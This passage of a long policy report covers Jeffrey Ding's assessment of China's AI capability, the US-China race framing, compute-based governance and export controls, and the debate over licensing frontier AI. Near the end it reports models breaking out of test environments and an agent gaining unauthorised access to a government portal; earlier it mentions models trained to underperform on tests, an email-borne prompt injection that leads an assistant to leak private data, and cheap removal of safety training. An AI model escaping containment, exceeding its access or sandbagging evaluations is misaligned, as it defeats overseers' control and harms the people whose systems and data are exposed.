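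Ding disputed four common beliefs about China, including that its AI planning began with the State Council's plan. A month before that plan, the city of Tianjin had announced a $5 billion AI fund, and a 2016 five-year plan had ranked AI sixth among 69 major tasks. Many features of the State Council's plan, such as state-funded megaprojects, came from a 2006 science plan.

Ding also disputed the belief that the government directed everything from the top. He described ministries competing for control of AI policy, with the official number of agencies involved growing to 15. Companies and scholars argued over whether to protect personal data or make it available to AI developers. Local governments and state-owned companies had set up 911 investment funds, none of which had yet sold a stake in a company at a profit.

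Ding also challenged the belief that hardly anyone in China discussed AI safety or ethics. The Tencent book called for "strong regulations", and speakers at a Beijing seminar disagreed openly about how far the law should anticipate AI's problems. But he also noted that only one of the more than 150 people at a 2017 conference on beneficial AI at Asilomar in California worked at a Chinese institution. The same was true of only three of the 3,462 researchers who signed an open letter against autonomous weapons. Ding claimed only that serious discussion was emerging, and this evidence supports no more than that.

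### How the index works

Ding tested the remaining belief, that China was winning, by dividing national capability into four "drivers" (hardware, data, research and companies). For each driver he found one to three figures to use as proxies for a country's strength, expressed them as shares of the world total and averaged them. His AI Potential Index is the average of the four results, so a country that controlled all of the world's AI would score 100.

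| Driver | What Ding measured | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Semiconductor production; financing of makers of FPGAs, a type of reprogrammable chip | 5.8 | 46.2 |
| Data | Mobile phone users | 20.0 | 5.5 |
| Research | Number of AI experts; presentations at AAAI, a leading AI conference | 16.8 | 37.3 |
| Companies | Number of AI companies; investment from 2012 to 2016; start-up funding in 2017 | 25.9 | 41.1 |
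| **Index** | Average of the four | **17** | **33** |

China led only in data, so the argument that it was ahead depended on how much data mattered. Qi Lu, then chief operating officer of the Chinese search company Baidu, thought data mattered most. Ding tested this by changing the weight given to each driver and reported that the two countries would tie only if data counted more than four times as much as each of the others.

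His own equation gives a higher figure, about 5.2. He multiplied the data scores by a number, divided the other scores by it, and found that the countries tied when it was 2.29. The relative weight of data is that number squared, so data would make up nearly two thirds of the index instead of a quarter. The weights could also favour America. If hardware counted three times as much as each other driver, China would score 13 and the United States 37.

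The scores also depended on the choice of figures. China received 6.6 per cent of the world's investment in AI companies from 2012 to 2016, but 48 per cent of start-up funding in 2017. If Ding had used only the 2017 figure for companies, China would have scored 23 and America 32. His conference figures were from 2015, when Americans gave more than twice as many presentations as the Chinese, but Kania had already reported that the same conference accepted about equal numbers of papers from the two countries in 2017. Estimates of skilled workers varied even more. Ding's source gave America twice as many AI experts as China, while Kania's LinkedIn data, which probably missed many people in China, gave it 17 times as many people in AI jobs.

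The data measure was the weakest. Ding's figure of 416.7 million American mobile users is larger than the country's population, so it must count subscriptions. Neither the number of subscriptions nor the number of users shows how useful a country's data is for training AI. A developer needs both data and chips, but the index adds the drivers together, so a high score for data can make up for a low score for chips.

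Ding called the index a first cut and told readers to look at relative sizes, not exact numbers. The American lead holds under any reasonable change to the figures, but the claim that China had half of America's capability depends heavily on the choice of figures.

### The argument over an arms race

Ding also questioned whether the United States and China were competing for the same goal. He thought China's main and most immediate reason for developing AI was economic growth, and he found little material evidence of military use, though he noted that the most sensitive projects would be secret. American chip makers sold to China, researchers from both countries wrote papers together, and the number of American-backed investments in Chinese AI start-ups rose from 5 in 2016 to 20 in 2017. His index doesn't fit this argument well, because it scores countries by their share of a world total,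 so one country's share can grow only if another's shrinks.

That November, Ding and two other researchers linked to GovAI, Remco Zwetsloot and Helen Toner, responded to Lee's book at greater length in a Foreign Affairs review essay, *Beyond The AI Arms Race*. They praised his account of Chinese technology companies but rejected his argument that China would match or overtake the United States. Lee believed that recent progress came from a single breakthrough, deep learning, and that the remaining work was to turn it into products. The reviewers argued that deep learning had advanced through many small and medium-sized innovations and was still doing so, so America's strength in basic research would remain valuable.

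They also disputed Lee's description of China as the "Saudi Arabia of data". Unlike oil, a data set is mostly useful for questions about its own subject. Records of what Chinese readers click on help to predict their future clicks, but are of little use to a navy. Large state programmes also tended to deliver less than they promised. China's semiconductor fund, which commentators put at $150 billion, had invested only $12 billion since 2014, while Samsung spent nearly $27 billion on its chip business in 2017 alone.

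Zwetsloot and colleagues worried that exaggerating China's strength would make the race more dangerous, because fear could push governments to deploy accident-prone weapons too early or spread dangerous technology by mistake. Schmidt also disliked the term "arms race" and, like the reviewers, wanted more money for basic research. But he had told his audience that he didn't care whether the country acted out of fear or from a position of leadership. They disagreed partly about whether the reason matters. It matters little if frightened officials only fund more science, but if they also cut corners on safety, the reviewers were right to care about the language.

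Some defence analysts also questioned the idea, common to most headlines of the time, that AI was a contest between two countries. CNAS's *The Algorithms of August* (2018) predicted many separate arms races, because AI is a general-purpose technology rather than a single weapon. In 2019 Ding put his case to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Is China Taking the Lead in AI?* reported his view that anxiety about China's plans might be overblown. Ding argued that China's overall position was more complicated than suggested by measures such as facial recognition patents, of which China won some 900 in 2017 and America fewer than 150.

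Policymakers in Washington adopted the race frame anyway. In July 2025 the Trump administration published an action plan, *Winning the AI Race*, which Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* criticised for treating AI as a contest with one finish line. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* names Schmidt and the research centre CSET among those who appear to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Toner and Zwetsloot, who had opposed the frame in their essay, both went to work at CSET soon after writing it.

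### Invention and diffusion

Ding kept translating Chinese writing about AI into English for his ChinAI newsletter, including arguments among Chinese researchers that official plans leave out. In 2023 he and Jenny Xiao published *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape*, a GovAI study of 26 large Chinese models. It describes how government, companies and universities worked together on the models, and how Chinese researchers discussed the models' ethics and governance.

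His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) examines how new technologies change which country is strongest. Ding argues that the largest gains come from general-purpose technologies, which raise productivity only after many industries have adapted to them, often over decades. In his view, the advantage goes to countries that train large numbers of ordinary engineers and connect them with researchers, whereas a common view is that it goes to the country that first dominates the newest industries.

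One of his cases is the United States in the late nineteenth century. Germany was stronger in some new science-based industries, such as chemicals, but America spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and became the leading economy. Another is Japan, which led in consumer electronics and some types of chip in the 1980s but didn't overtake the United States, where computers spread through more of the economy.

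Lee had also argued that applying AI matters more than making new discoveries, and described a race over "who can implement faster and better" (Fortune, 2018). He and Ding differ over what counts as implementation. Lee drew his evidence largely from Chinese entrepreneurs and consumer apps, while Ding looks at how widely a technology spreads through the economy, and by that measure he finds China weaker than its research output suggests.

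The theory rests on only a few historical cases, and AI may not spread like steam engines. Lee pointed out that software can be copied instantly anywhere, so diffusion may take years instead of decades. A short lead could also matter a great deal if AI speeds up AI research, or if one new capability gives a military advantage before anyone else has it.

### The forecasts and the record

China did not overtake the United States within two years of Lee's forecast or draw level within the five years Schmidt predicted. The Wire China, looking back on *AI Superpowers*, found that Lee had expected a few companies in both countries to gather most of the wealth from AI, but that most of the activity had taken place in the United States. Ding was right that China was behind, and right to doubt that it would catch up in hardware soon, if ever. American export controls on advanced chips have since made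 catching up harder.

Data came to matter in a way neither man had measured. The models that set off the current AI boom learned mostly from text on the public internet, which developers in many countries could collect, so China's lead in phone users gave it little advantage. Ding had allowed for something like this, citing Toner's point that later algorithms might need less ready-made data.

His description of Chinese research as high in quality but lacking in fundamental innovation has held up less well. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's best public reasoning model on many tests. R1 was an open-weight model, meaning anyone could download its trained parameters. Its developers had also found ways to train and run models more cheaply. Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, have released strong open-weight models since.

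DeepSeek is also relevant to the belief that the state directs China's AI development from the top down. In 2017 the science ministry chose Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and the speech recognition company iFlytek to lead national AI platforms. DeepSeek, which grew out of a hedge fund, was not among them. Alibaba was a reasonable choice, but the ministry did not foresee the company that would attract the most attention.

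In 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, also estimated the gap in months. These findings are consistent with Ding's figures of 17 and 33, because he measured the inputs to AI development and the newer studies compare the results. A country with far fewer chips and much less money can still follow closely, because repeating a known advance costs less than making it. Ding had noted in 2018 that Chinese researchers could quickly replicate the most advanced algorithms.

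A lag in months is easy to misread. If progress speeds up, a seven-month lag means a larger gap in ability. Developers can tune models to do well on popular tests, which makes a follower look closer than it is. Outsiders can compare only the models that companies let them use. The figure also leaves out how many users a country's chips can serve, which matters more as people hand longer tasks to AI.

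None of these measures tracks diffusion. On Ding's theory, the important numbers are how many factories, hospitals and offices use AI well and how many engineers can adapt it for them. Open-weight models make diffusion harder to connect with the race between developers, because an American hospital can run a Chinese model on its own computers. The country that builds a model may therefore not be the one that gains most from it.

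## Governing AI through computing power

American export controls on chips rest on the assumption that a government can withhold hardware from a rival more easily than software or knowledge. Dafoe's 2018 agenda gave the idea little space, but compute has since become one of GovAI's main subjects. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of why governments might want to act on compute.

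Five of the paper's 19 authors listed an affiliation with OpenAI and four with GovAI, and most of the others worked at universities. Not every author favoured every policy the paper described. Their argument starts from the growing amount of compute that frontier AI has needed. The amount used to train notable systems has doubled about every six months since 2010. As long as that growth continues, a government that can see and control large amounts of compute has some control over who builds frontier AI.

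They expected governments to regulate the use of AI too, but doubted this would be enough to address the worst risks. Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips, but running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen, so someone who steals a finished model or downloads an open-weight one can run it without regulators noticing.

### Four properties of compute

Large amounts of compute are *detectable*. Amazon's cloud business announced a cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, which would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. A site like that needs a large building, a power connection and permits, and it is often visible in satellite images. The images don't show what the chips are doing, however, and most large data centres hold ordinary servers rather than AI chips.

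Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that its owner can keep others from using it. A chip can do only so much work at once, and whoever holds it can disconnect a user. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can spread at almost no cost once published. In the 1970s, for example, the American government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed.

A regulator can *quantify* compute by counting chips and looking up their speed and memory. AI also depends on skilled people, but their skill is much harder to measure. Citation counts, for example, favour older researchers and certain fields.

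Finally, a few companies dominate the *supply chain*. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines that print the finest circuit patterns. The Taiwanese company TSMC uses them to make most of the world's advanced AI chips, and Nvidia designs more than 90 per cent of the graphics chips in data centres. A few governments can therefore affect buyers everywhere. A new competitor would struggle to enter the market, since EUV machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop.

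### Three uses

Sastry and colleagues describe three ways governments could use compute. One is to find out who is building what. Cloud companies and developers could report large training runs, and chip makers could record each sale in an international registry. Better information might also calm rivalries between states. During the Cold War, mistaken estimates of Soviet missile numbers created pressure for a larger American arsenal, and secret AI projects could cause similar fears.

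Governments could also steer compute towards projects they favour. Some already give academics subsidised access, and they could do the same for poorer countries or for research on defences against cyberattacks. A more drastic idea is a "compute reserve", which would buy most new AI chips at market prices and release them gradually. If AI were moving too fast for society to adapt, the reserve might release only half of six months' orders.

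The third use is enforcing rules. A cloud company could cut off a customer who breaks them. Chip makers could also limit how many other chips each chip can communicate with at full speed, so that nobody could link thousands of them for a large training run. Another proposal would make very large runs impossible until several parties had approved them, much as locks on American nuclear weapons require more than one authorised person. Sastry and colleagues call the proposals that depend on changing the chips highly speculative.

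### Risks to privacy, the economy and the balance of power

The same paper describes at length how these policies could go wrong. Monitoring what people compute could expose private lives and trade secrets, and a database of every large training run would be an obvious target for spies. Identity checks that affect only a few companies today could cover much of the industry as everyone uses more compute, which would slow ordinary business. A cap on chip production would raise prices and do the most harm to buyers who can barely afford chips now.

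The most serious risk is concentration of power. A government that decides who gets chips could favour its friends or suppress its critics, and companies might lobby it to exclude competitors. Hackers could also gain control of a remote off switch. These dangers are greatest for the measures that would give governments the most control, so the case for those measures depends on the likelihood of the catastrophes they are meant to prevent.

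Sastry and colleagues propose limiting the rules to industrial-scale AI computing. They estimate that data-centre AI chips made up less than 1 per cent of advanced chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips. Rules for these chips would not affect phones or laptops. Consumer hardware would be harder to exempt if developers learned to train large models on many ordinary gaming chips, which was not feasible in 2024.

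### Counting the operations

Training compute is the total number of calculations used to train a model. It is usually measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as adding or multiplying two decimal numbers. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 20,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 FLOP per second, about the speed of an H100.

1. Together the chips can perform 20,000 × 10^15, or 2 × 10^19, FLOP per second.
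2. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data. At 35 per cent utilisation, the cluster actually performs 7 × 10^18 FLOP per second.
3. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the run uses about 5 × 10^25 FLOP.

The run takes 43.2 million chip-hours. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, assumed that an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which would put the cost at about $78 million. Sastry and colleagues used Amazon's price of about $5.60, which would put it at about $240 million. Only a large or very well-funded organisation could afford either amount.

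The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a threshold this run would pass after about 17 days. The company can argue that its model does not pose such a risk. The European Commission can also put a model below the threshold in the same category on other grounds, such as its number of users.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set a threshold of 10^26 operations, which the same cluster would take about 165 days to reach. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and New York have since used 10^26 in their frontier AI laws.

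The order also required companies to report clusters capable of more than 10^20 FLOP per second. The cluster in the example has a fifth of that capacity, so its owner would not have had to report it, even though it could train a model using more than 10^26 FLOP in under six months. Regulators therefore need reports on training runs as well as clusters.

Rules based on compute must also specify which calculations count. Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Later adjustments usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and developers made them too often for repeated measurement to be practical. The EU's Act also counts later training and the production of synthetic data. The broader rule suits current practice better, because since 2024 developers have put much more compute into reinforcement learning,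 which takes place after pre-training and rewards a model for good answers.

### Thresholds as a first filter

Heim and Koessler, both then at GovAI, called compute a "very crude proxy" for risk but argued that it is still the best way to decide which models deserve a closer look. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction errors, fewer errors tend to bring new abilities, and new abilities tend to increase risk. They called the proxy crude because each of these relationships is imprecise.

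Their main reason is that a developer can estimate a model's training compute before the run begins, from the model's design and the amount of data. A cloud company can check the figure without seeing the model. Tests of dangerous capabilities are a better guide to risk, but nobody can run them until the model exists. Developers can also choose easy tests or train a model to do badly when tested. A developer that uses less compute to stay under a threshold generally gets a weaker model.

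The EU's Digital Services Act similarly puts extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, although size does not prove that a platform is harmful. Heim and Koessler wanted a compute threshold to start an inquiry into a model, and tests to then determine which safeguards the model needs. They thought that most rules on AI should not depend on compute. A biased hiring system, for instance, can harm applicants however little compute its developer used.

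Heim and Koessler were less definite about how to update thresholds. As training becomes more efficient, a given ability needs less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold. But it may also need to rise, because more companies, including small ones, will then pass any fixed figure, and regulators may learn that models just above it are harmless. Heim and Koessler left the decision to regulators and wanted them to review the American figures at least every few months.

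### Cloud companies as intermediaries

A regulator also needs someone to check what developers report. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), a GovAI paper, proposes giving this job to the companies that rent out chips. It covers how they could protect models against theft, keep records, verify customers and help enforce rules.

Cloud companies already have much of the information. They bill by the chip-hour, so a company would know that a customer had used 43.2 million chip-hours and could calculate the most compute the customer's model could have taken. It could also guess from network traffic whether the chips were training a model or serving users, because chips that serve users need a constant internet connection, while chips used for training mostly read data stored nearby.

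Cloud companies want to sell compute, however, so Sastry and colleagues thought that regulators should decide who gets access and the companies should only carry out the decision. A customer could also split a large run among several providers and stay below the threshold at each. Splitting a run is inefficient, but better methods would make it easier. Regulating through cloud companies also does little about developers that own their data centres, or governments that train models in secret.

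### How many models will pass the thresholds

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) estimated how many models would pass each of several thresholds by 2028. Iyngkarran Kumar led the work as a GovAI fellow.

They first projected the compute available for AI. Extrapolating from past training runs gave growth of 6.3 times a year, while another forecast gave 3.4. They gave the lower figure three times as much weight, for a combined estimate of about 4.1. Next they assumed that 40 per cent of this compute would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30 per cent after that. Finally, they divided the training compute among models of different sizes, following the pattern of 2017 to 2023, when most of it went to models within a factor of ten of the year's largest.

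The table shows the median forecast of the total number of models above each level.

| Training compute | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 | 90 per cent range for 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10^25 FLOP | 45 | 77 | 165 | 103–306 |
| Above 10^26 FLOP | 7 | 24 | 81 | 45–148 |
| Above 10^27 FLOP | 0 | 2 | 27 | 9–56 |
| Above 10^28 FLOP | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0–8 |

When the paper came out in April 2025, there were about 30 public models above 10^25 and two above 10^26. Kumar and Manning reported that their ranges contained every count from 2020 to 2023 and took this as considerable evidence for the forecast. This is weaker evidence than they claimed, because they had fitted the model to data from the same years. The forecast also depends on the share of compute that goes to training, and public estimates of that share differ widely.

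The numbers include some Chinese models that nobody will offer in Europe and some models that came out before the EU's rules took effect, so they are not a count of the models that European regulators will oversee. But companies that substantially modify someone else's model may also have to comply, which could increase the regulators' workload.

Kumar and Manning also tested a threshold that rises as the largest models grow. A rule covering only models within a factor of ten of the largest one so far would apply to about 15 new models a year through 2028. That would be easier to administer, but the rule could stop covering a model because a competitor had trained a larger one, even though the first model was no less dangerous than before.

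### Does compute predict risk?

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist who led the AI company Cohere's research lab, published the best-known critique of thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She concluded that thresholds fixed in law were "shortsighted" and would probably fail to reduce risk.

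Two good examples support her argument. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, surpassed human experts after training with less than 10^23 FLOP, under a hundredth of the estimated training compute for GPT-4. Researchers also removed the safety training from Meta's open-weight Llama 2 Chat with one chip and $200. This barely changed the model's training compute, but it then answered most requests for harmful information.

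Heim and Koessler agreed that the link between computing power and risk is weak, but replied that Hooker had misunderstood what thresholds are for and how existing laws use them. Their reply is convincing for models above the threshold, because a harmless one can pass its tests and avoid further duties. It is less convincing for dangerous models below the threshold, which may not be tested at all. The EU can designate such a model, but only after someone notices it.

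### Efficiency and distillation

Training efficiency has improved quickly enough to make the 2023 thresholds look outdated. Ord (2025) wrote in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been falling about fourfold a year, through better algorithms and cheaper chips. Heim and Koessler reported that the compute a dollar buys doubles every 2.1 years, or grows about 1.4-fold a year. Better algorithms would then cut the compute needed by a factor of nearly three each year. GPT-4 used an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so three years after its release a similar model would need less than 10^24, under a tenth of the EU's threshold.

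DeepSeek's R1, which roughly matched OpenAI's best public reasoning model, is a real example. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3, the base model for R1, took about 2.8 million chip-hours. At the speed and utilisation in the earlier example, that is about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a third of the EU's threshold. The figure leaves out earlier experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1, though that training used far less computing power than the main run.

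Distillation lowers the requirement further. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large model's answers, which gives it abilities that would have taken much more compute to learn directly. DeepSeek did this with R1 and released six smaller models, some of which run on an ordinary computer. Anyone can do the same with an open-weight model without paying for the original training.

Sastry and colleagues had expected efficiency to improve, and argued that the improvements would help the leading companies too. A company with a hundred times more compute can use the same methods to build something better, so new and poorly understood abilities should still appear first in the largest models. R1 fits this argument fairly well, since it matched an existing American model instead of passing it. But the argument applies only to new dangers. An ability that is dangerous in itself, such as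 helping someone make a virus, stays dangerous after small models acquire it.

### Compute at the time of use

Ord wrote mainly about a newer problem, which is that training thresholds don't count *inference*, the computing done when somebody uses a trained model. Reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 do better when they use more inference compute on a question.

Ord estimated that multiplying inference by ten improves results about as much as multiplying pre-training compute by five (more exactly, by 10^0.7). By this estimate, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP, far below both the European and the American thresholds, would perform about as well with 10,000 times the normal inference as a model trained with 10^27 FLOP, which is above both thresholds.

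He cautioned that extra inference helps most with problems whose answers are easy to check, such as mathematics and programming, and that many methods stop improving after a certain point. That point was rising quickly, though, and OpenAI had shown its o3 model using 10,000 times as much compute as its smallest reasoning model. Heim and Koessler had predicted in 2024 that improvements after training would not let models skip several generations of scaling. R1 did better than GPT-4 with perhaps a sixth of the training compute, which counts against that prediction, although better algorithms explain part of the difference.

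Adding inference to the threshold would be hard, because the same model could fall above or below it depending on how somebody used it. Ord suggested a lower threshold, perhaps 10^24, for models trained to make good use of extra inference, but he thought this would make the rules more complicated and less clear. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports a similar view across recent research, that training thresholds remain useful for screening but are not enough to regulate AI on their own.

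Inference still needs chips, so Ord's argument does less to weaken other kinds of compute governance. If a model needs 100 times more compute per task, its owner can run only a hundredth as many tasks on the same chips, and anyone who steals the model still needs chips to run it. However, inference is harder to detect than a large training run because it can be spread over many smaller data centres.

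### Export controls as a test

Export controls are the largest real test of whether governments can keep anyone from getting computing power. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. The rules apply to countries and companies rather than to uses, because officials cannot see what a buyer does with a chip. As a result, the rules also block harmless research.

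Sastry and colleagues described how buyers and sellers soon got around the rules by smuggling chips, using chips just below the limits and renting restricted chips through cloud companies. Nvidia designed the H800 for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips than the H100, and sold it legally until the United States tightened the rules in October 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Based on the power figures for Amazon's cluster, these would draw less than 3 megawatts, making them much harder to spot from above than a 25-megawatt site.

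Chinese developers nevertheless had fewer and worse chips than they wanted. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models trail by about seven months, but nobody knows how large the gap would have been without the controls.

The controls also depend on continued government support. Biden's last export rule would have restricted chips in much of the world and controlled the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. That December, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a more powerful chip than the H800, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a quarter of the revenue.

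Controls on chip-making machines have been harder to evade. The Netherlands began blocking sales of ASML's EUV machines to China in 2019. These machines are hard to smuggle because they are the size of a bus and need ASML's engineers to keep them running. But each restriction gives China another reason to build its own supply chain. Sastry and colleagues expected that to be extremely difficult, but if China succeeds, the United States and its allies will lose much of their control over who gets AI chips.

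## Proposals to regulate frontier AI by law

Governments that use computing power to identify frontier developers still have to decide what to require of them. In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that companies would probably not regulate themselves well enough. They argued that governments would need to set safety standards for the most advanced models and make developers meet them, and might eventually have to license the companies that build them.

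The paper had 24 authors. Four of them, Markus Anderljung, Anton Korinek, Jonas Schuett and Robert Trager, listed GovAI as an affiliation. Eight listed an AI developer, four of them OpenAI, two Google DeepMind, one Microsoft and one Cohere's research lab. A Harvard researcher contributed while working as a contractor for OpenAI, and the rest came from universities, think tanks and a law firm. Two of the OpenAI staff, Jade Leung and Cullen O'Keefe, had earlier worked with Dafoe's group. Not every author endorsed every claim. In a summary on GovAI's website, Anderljung, Schuett and Trager acknowledged that readers might suspect a bias towards companies and called the suspicion "healthy".

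### A definition and three problems

Anderljung and colleagues define frontier AI as highly capable foundation models whose abilities could be dangerous enough to pose severe risks to public safety. A foundation model learns from broad data, and people can adapt it to many tasks. Because the definition includes models that could be dangerous, rules could apply before anyone has confirmed the danger. The definition leaves out narrow systems, even deadly ones, such as a drug-discovery program that produced more than 40,000 candidate molecules when researchers used it to look for poisons. Anderljung and colleagues thought targeted laws could deal with such systems, since it is easier to hold people responsible for a tool they built to do harm.

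Some of the co-authors preferred to cover any model that exceeds existing abilities, because a regulator would otherwise have to judge how dangerous a model might be before knowing whether the law applied to it. The paper suggests exempting models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP as a starting point, but does not recommend a final legal definition. Sara Hooker, one of the co-authors, published her critique of compute thresholds a year later.

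The case for special rules rests on three problems. One is that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly. A model's average error falls smoothly as developers add compute, but particular skills, such as unscrambling words or answering questions in Farsi, have sometimes improved abruptly. Some researchers doubt that these jumps are real, but the argument depends only on the weaker claim that nobody can test a general model for everything it might be able to do. Users also find new abilities after release, for instance by connecting a model to a search engine.

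It is also hard to keep a model safe once people are using it. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email, and an AI assistant that reads it may follow them and send out its user's private data. Developers sometimes cannot tell harmful use from harmless use, because the same persuasive text could serve an advertiser or a propagandist.

The last problem is that models spread, and a trained model costs little to run. Meta gave selected researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023, and within a week somebody had posted the parameters online. Stanford researchers then used LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT for under $600, although later work found that the imitation fell short of ChatGPT.

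Anderljung and colleagues concluded that rules for particular settings, such as hospitals or power stations, would miss some of the worst risks, because inspectors cannot oversee a criminal who downloads a model as they would a hospital. They therefore wanted rules that covered models during development, at release and afterwards.

### Standards, reporting and licences

The paper describes three building blocks for such rules. Governments would support a process in which experts, companies and consumer representatives write safety standards. They would collect information from developers through registration, mandatory reporting, audits and whistleblower protection. They would also ensure that developers comply, first through voluntary certification, then through a regulator that can impose fines or, if necessary, through licensing.

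A government could require a licence to release a model, much as a drug company needs approval to sell a medicine. It could also require a licence to train a model, because thieves can steal a model before release and companies use their own models internally. American law already controls some research. It puts special conditions on test flights of experimental aircraft and requires laboratories that hold certain dangerous germs to register and accept inspections.

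Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest work, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other regulation seemed inadequate. They warned that licensing the models of 2023 could burden developers out of proportion to the risk. The summary on GovAI's website leaves open whether licensing was "warranted and feasible right now". The paper was therefore more cautious than many of its critics suggested, though it also gave licensing a detailed and respectable defence.

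Under the proposed initial safety standards, developers would assess a model's dangerous abilities and how reliably it does what people intend, and outside experts would test it too. The results would determine how the developer released it. Developers would then keep monitoring the model, with a lighter assessment about every three months. The table shows how the results might affect release.

| Assessed risk | Example | What the developer should do |
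|---|---|---|
| No severe risk | A chatbot that answers primary school biology questions | Release it without extra restrictions |
| None found, but much uncertainty | An assistant that reads scientific papers as well as a person but has no new insights | Limit who gets the trained parameters and monitor use, perhaps for 12 months |
| Severe risk in some uses | An assistant that helps to create vaccines but could also help to evade them | Check customers' identities, ban some uses and limit modification |
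| Severe risk that safeguards cannot contain | An assistant that can design a pandemic virus and order its manufacture | Keep it unreleased, guard it against theft and consider deleting it |

By 2025 some companies were treating new models much like the vaccine assistant and adding safeguards. They did this without a law, which showed that the standards were workable, but the companies alone decided when a model was safe enough.

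### The case against licensing

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, commented on the paper before it came out and then replied to it in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023). He argued that people can misuse any general-purpose tool, just as they can use any computer to send a blackmail letter. He concluded that a regulator that wants safe models will end up keeping the full model from the public and allowing only a restricted service, such as a chatbot.

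Anyone inside the company with the full model would then have far more power than everyone outside. People who wanted that power would steal the model, train their own for about $100 million, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that controlled access. Howard thought a licensing board might become the most powerful body in the world. He wanted governments to regulate risky uses instead, to require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and to protect that infrastructure, including machines that print DNA. He also wanted open models, so that thousands of independent security experts could use them for defence.

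Howard's best point is his warning that licensing could concentrate power. Anderljung and colleagues also list this risk, but they propose to address it with competition law and wide access to low-risk systems, and neither gives outsiders the full version of a powerful model. However, power has become concentrated without licences. By 2023 OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind were keeping their best models' parameters private, partly for competitive reasons. Licensing could make this worse by stopping other companies from sharing theirs.

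Events in 2026 weakened Howard's claim that "developing a model cannot be a harmful activity". According to the law firm Fladgate's newsletter, *AI Round-Up* (2026), Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all confirmed in September 2026 that models had broken out of test environments, in some cases reaching live systems. Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government portal for health statistics. Howard could answer that testing a model is a way of using it, but rules on use would then have to apply inside developers' laboratories, which is much of what Anderljung and colleagues wanted.

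The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had criticised licensing a month before the paper appeared, in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They argued that criminals would ignore the law and that, as training became cheaper, governments would need ever more intrusive surveillance to catch them. They estimated that Falcon, one of the best open models of the time, had cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which comes to $0.8 million at the lowest Amazon price they give and $2.3 million at the highest. Many organisations could afford either amount.

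They accepted that a licence only for the largest models might be easier to enforce, but thought it would gain a few years at most. An American law might gain less, since Chinese developers are only months behind. Whether the delay is worth the drawbacks depends on how people use the time.

Narayanan and Kapoor also thought concentration was itself a safety risk. If thousands of apps run on one company's model, one security flaw affects them all, and a job applicant whom the model rates badly may be rejected by every employer that uses it. They saw the campaign for licences as a form of regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. Tom Wheeler, who ran the Federal Communications Commission from 2013 to 2017, drew a similar lesson from the agency's more than three million licences to use the airwaves. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains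 the answers*, he called these licences a "blunt instrument" that protected the holders' rights more than it helped to oversee their behaviour. The comparison is imperfect, because a radio licence gives its holder exclusive use of a frequency, while a licence to train a model need not exclude anyone.

Supporters of licensing acknowledged these concerns. A post by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that employed one of the co-authors, said that some licensing of frontier AI was probably necessary, but only alongside competition rules and legal liability for developers. The main reason for preferring licences to liability alone, given in an article in Lawfare, is that courts can award damages only after a harm has occurred, which is too late if the harm is catastrophic.

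In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha and colleagues at Stanford examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing. They doubted that people had thought carefully enough about what each policy was for, and warned that policies often do not match the harm they should prevent. Some of the problems might call for changes to laws unrelated to AI, such as requiring companies that make DNA to screen their orders. Howard favoured tighter control of equipment for making DNA, as did Anderljung and colleagues.

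### The dispute over open models

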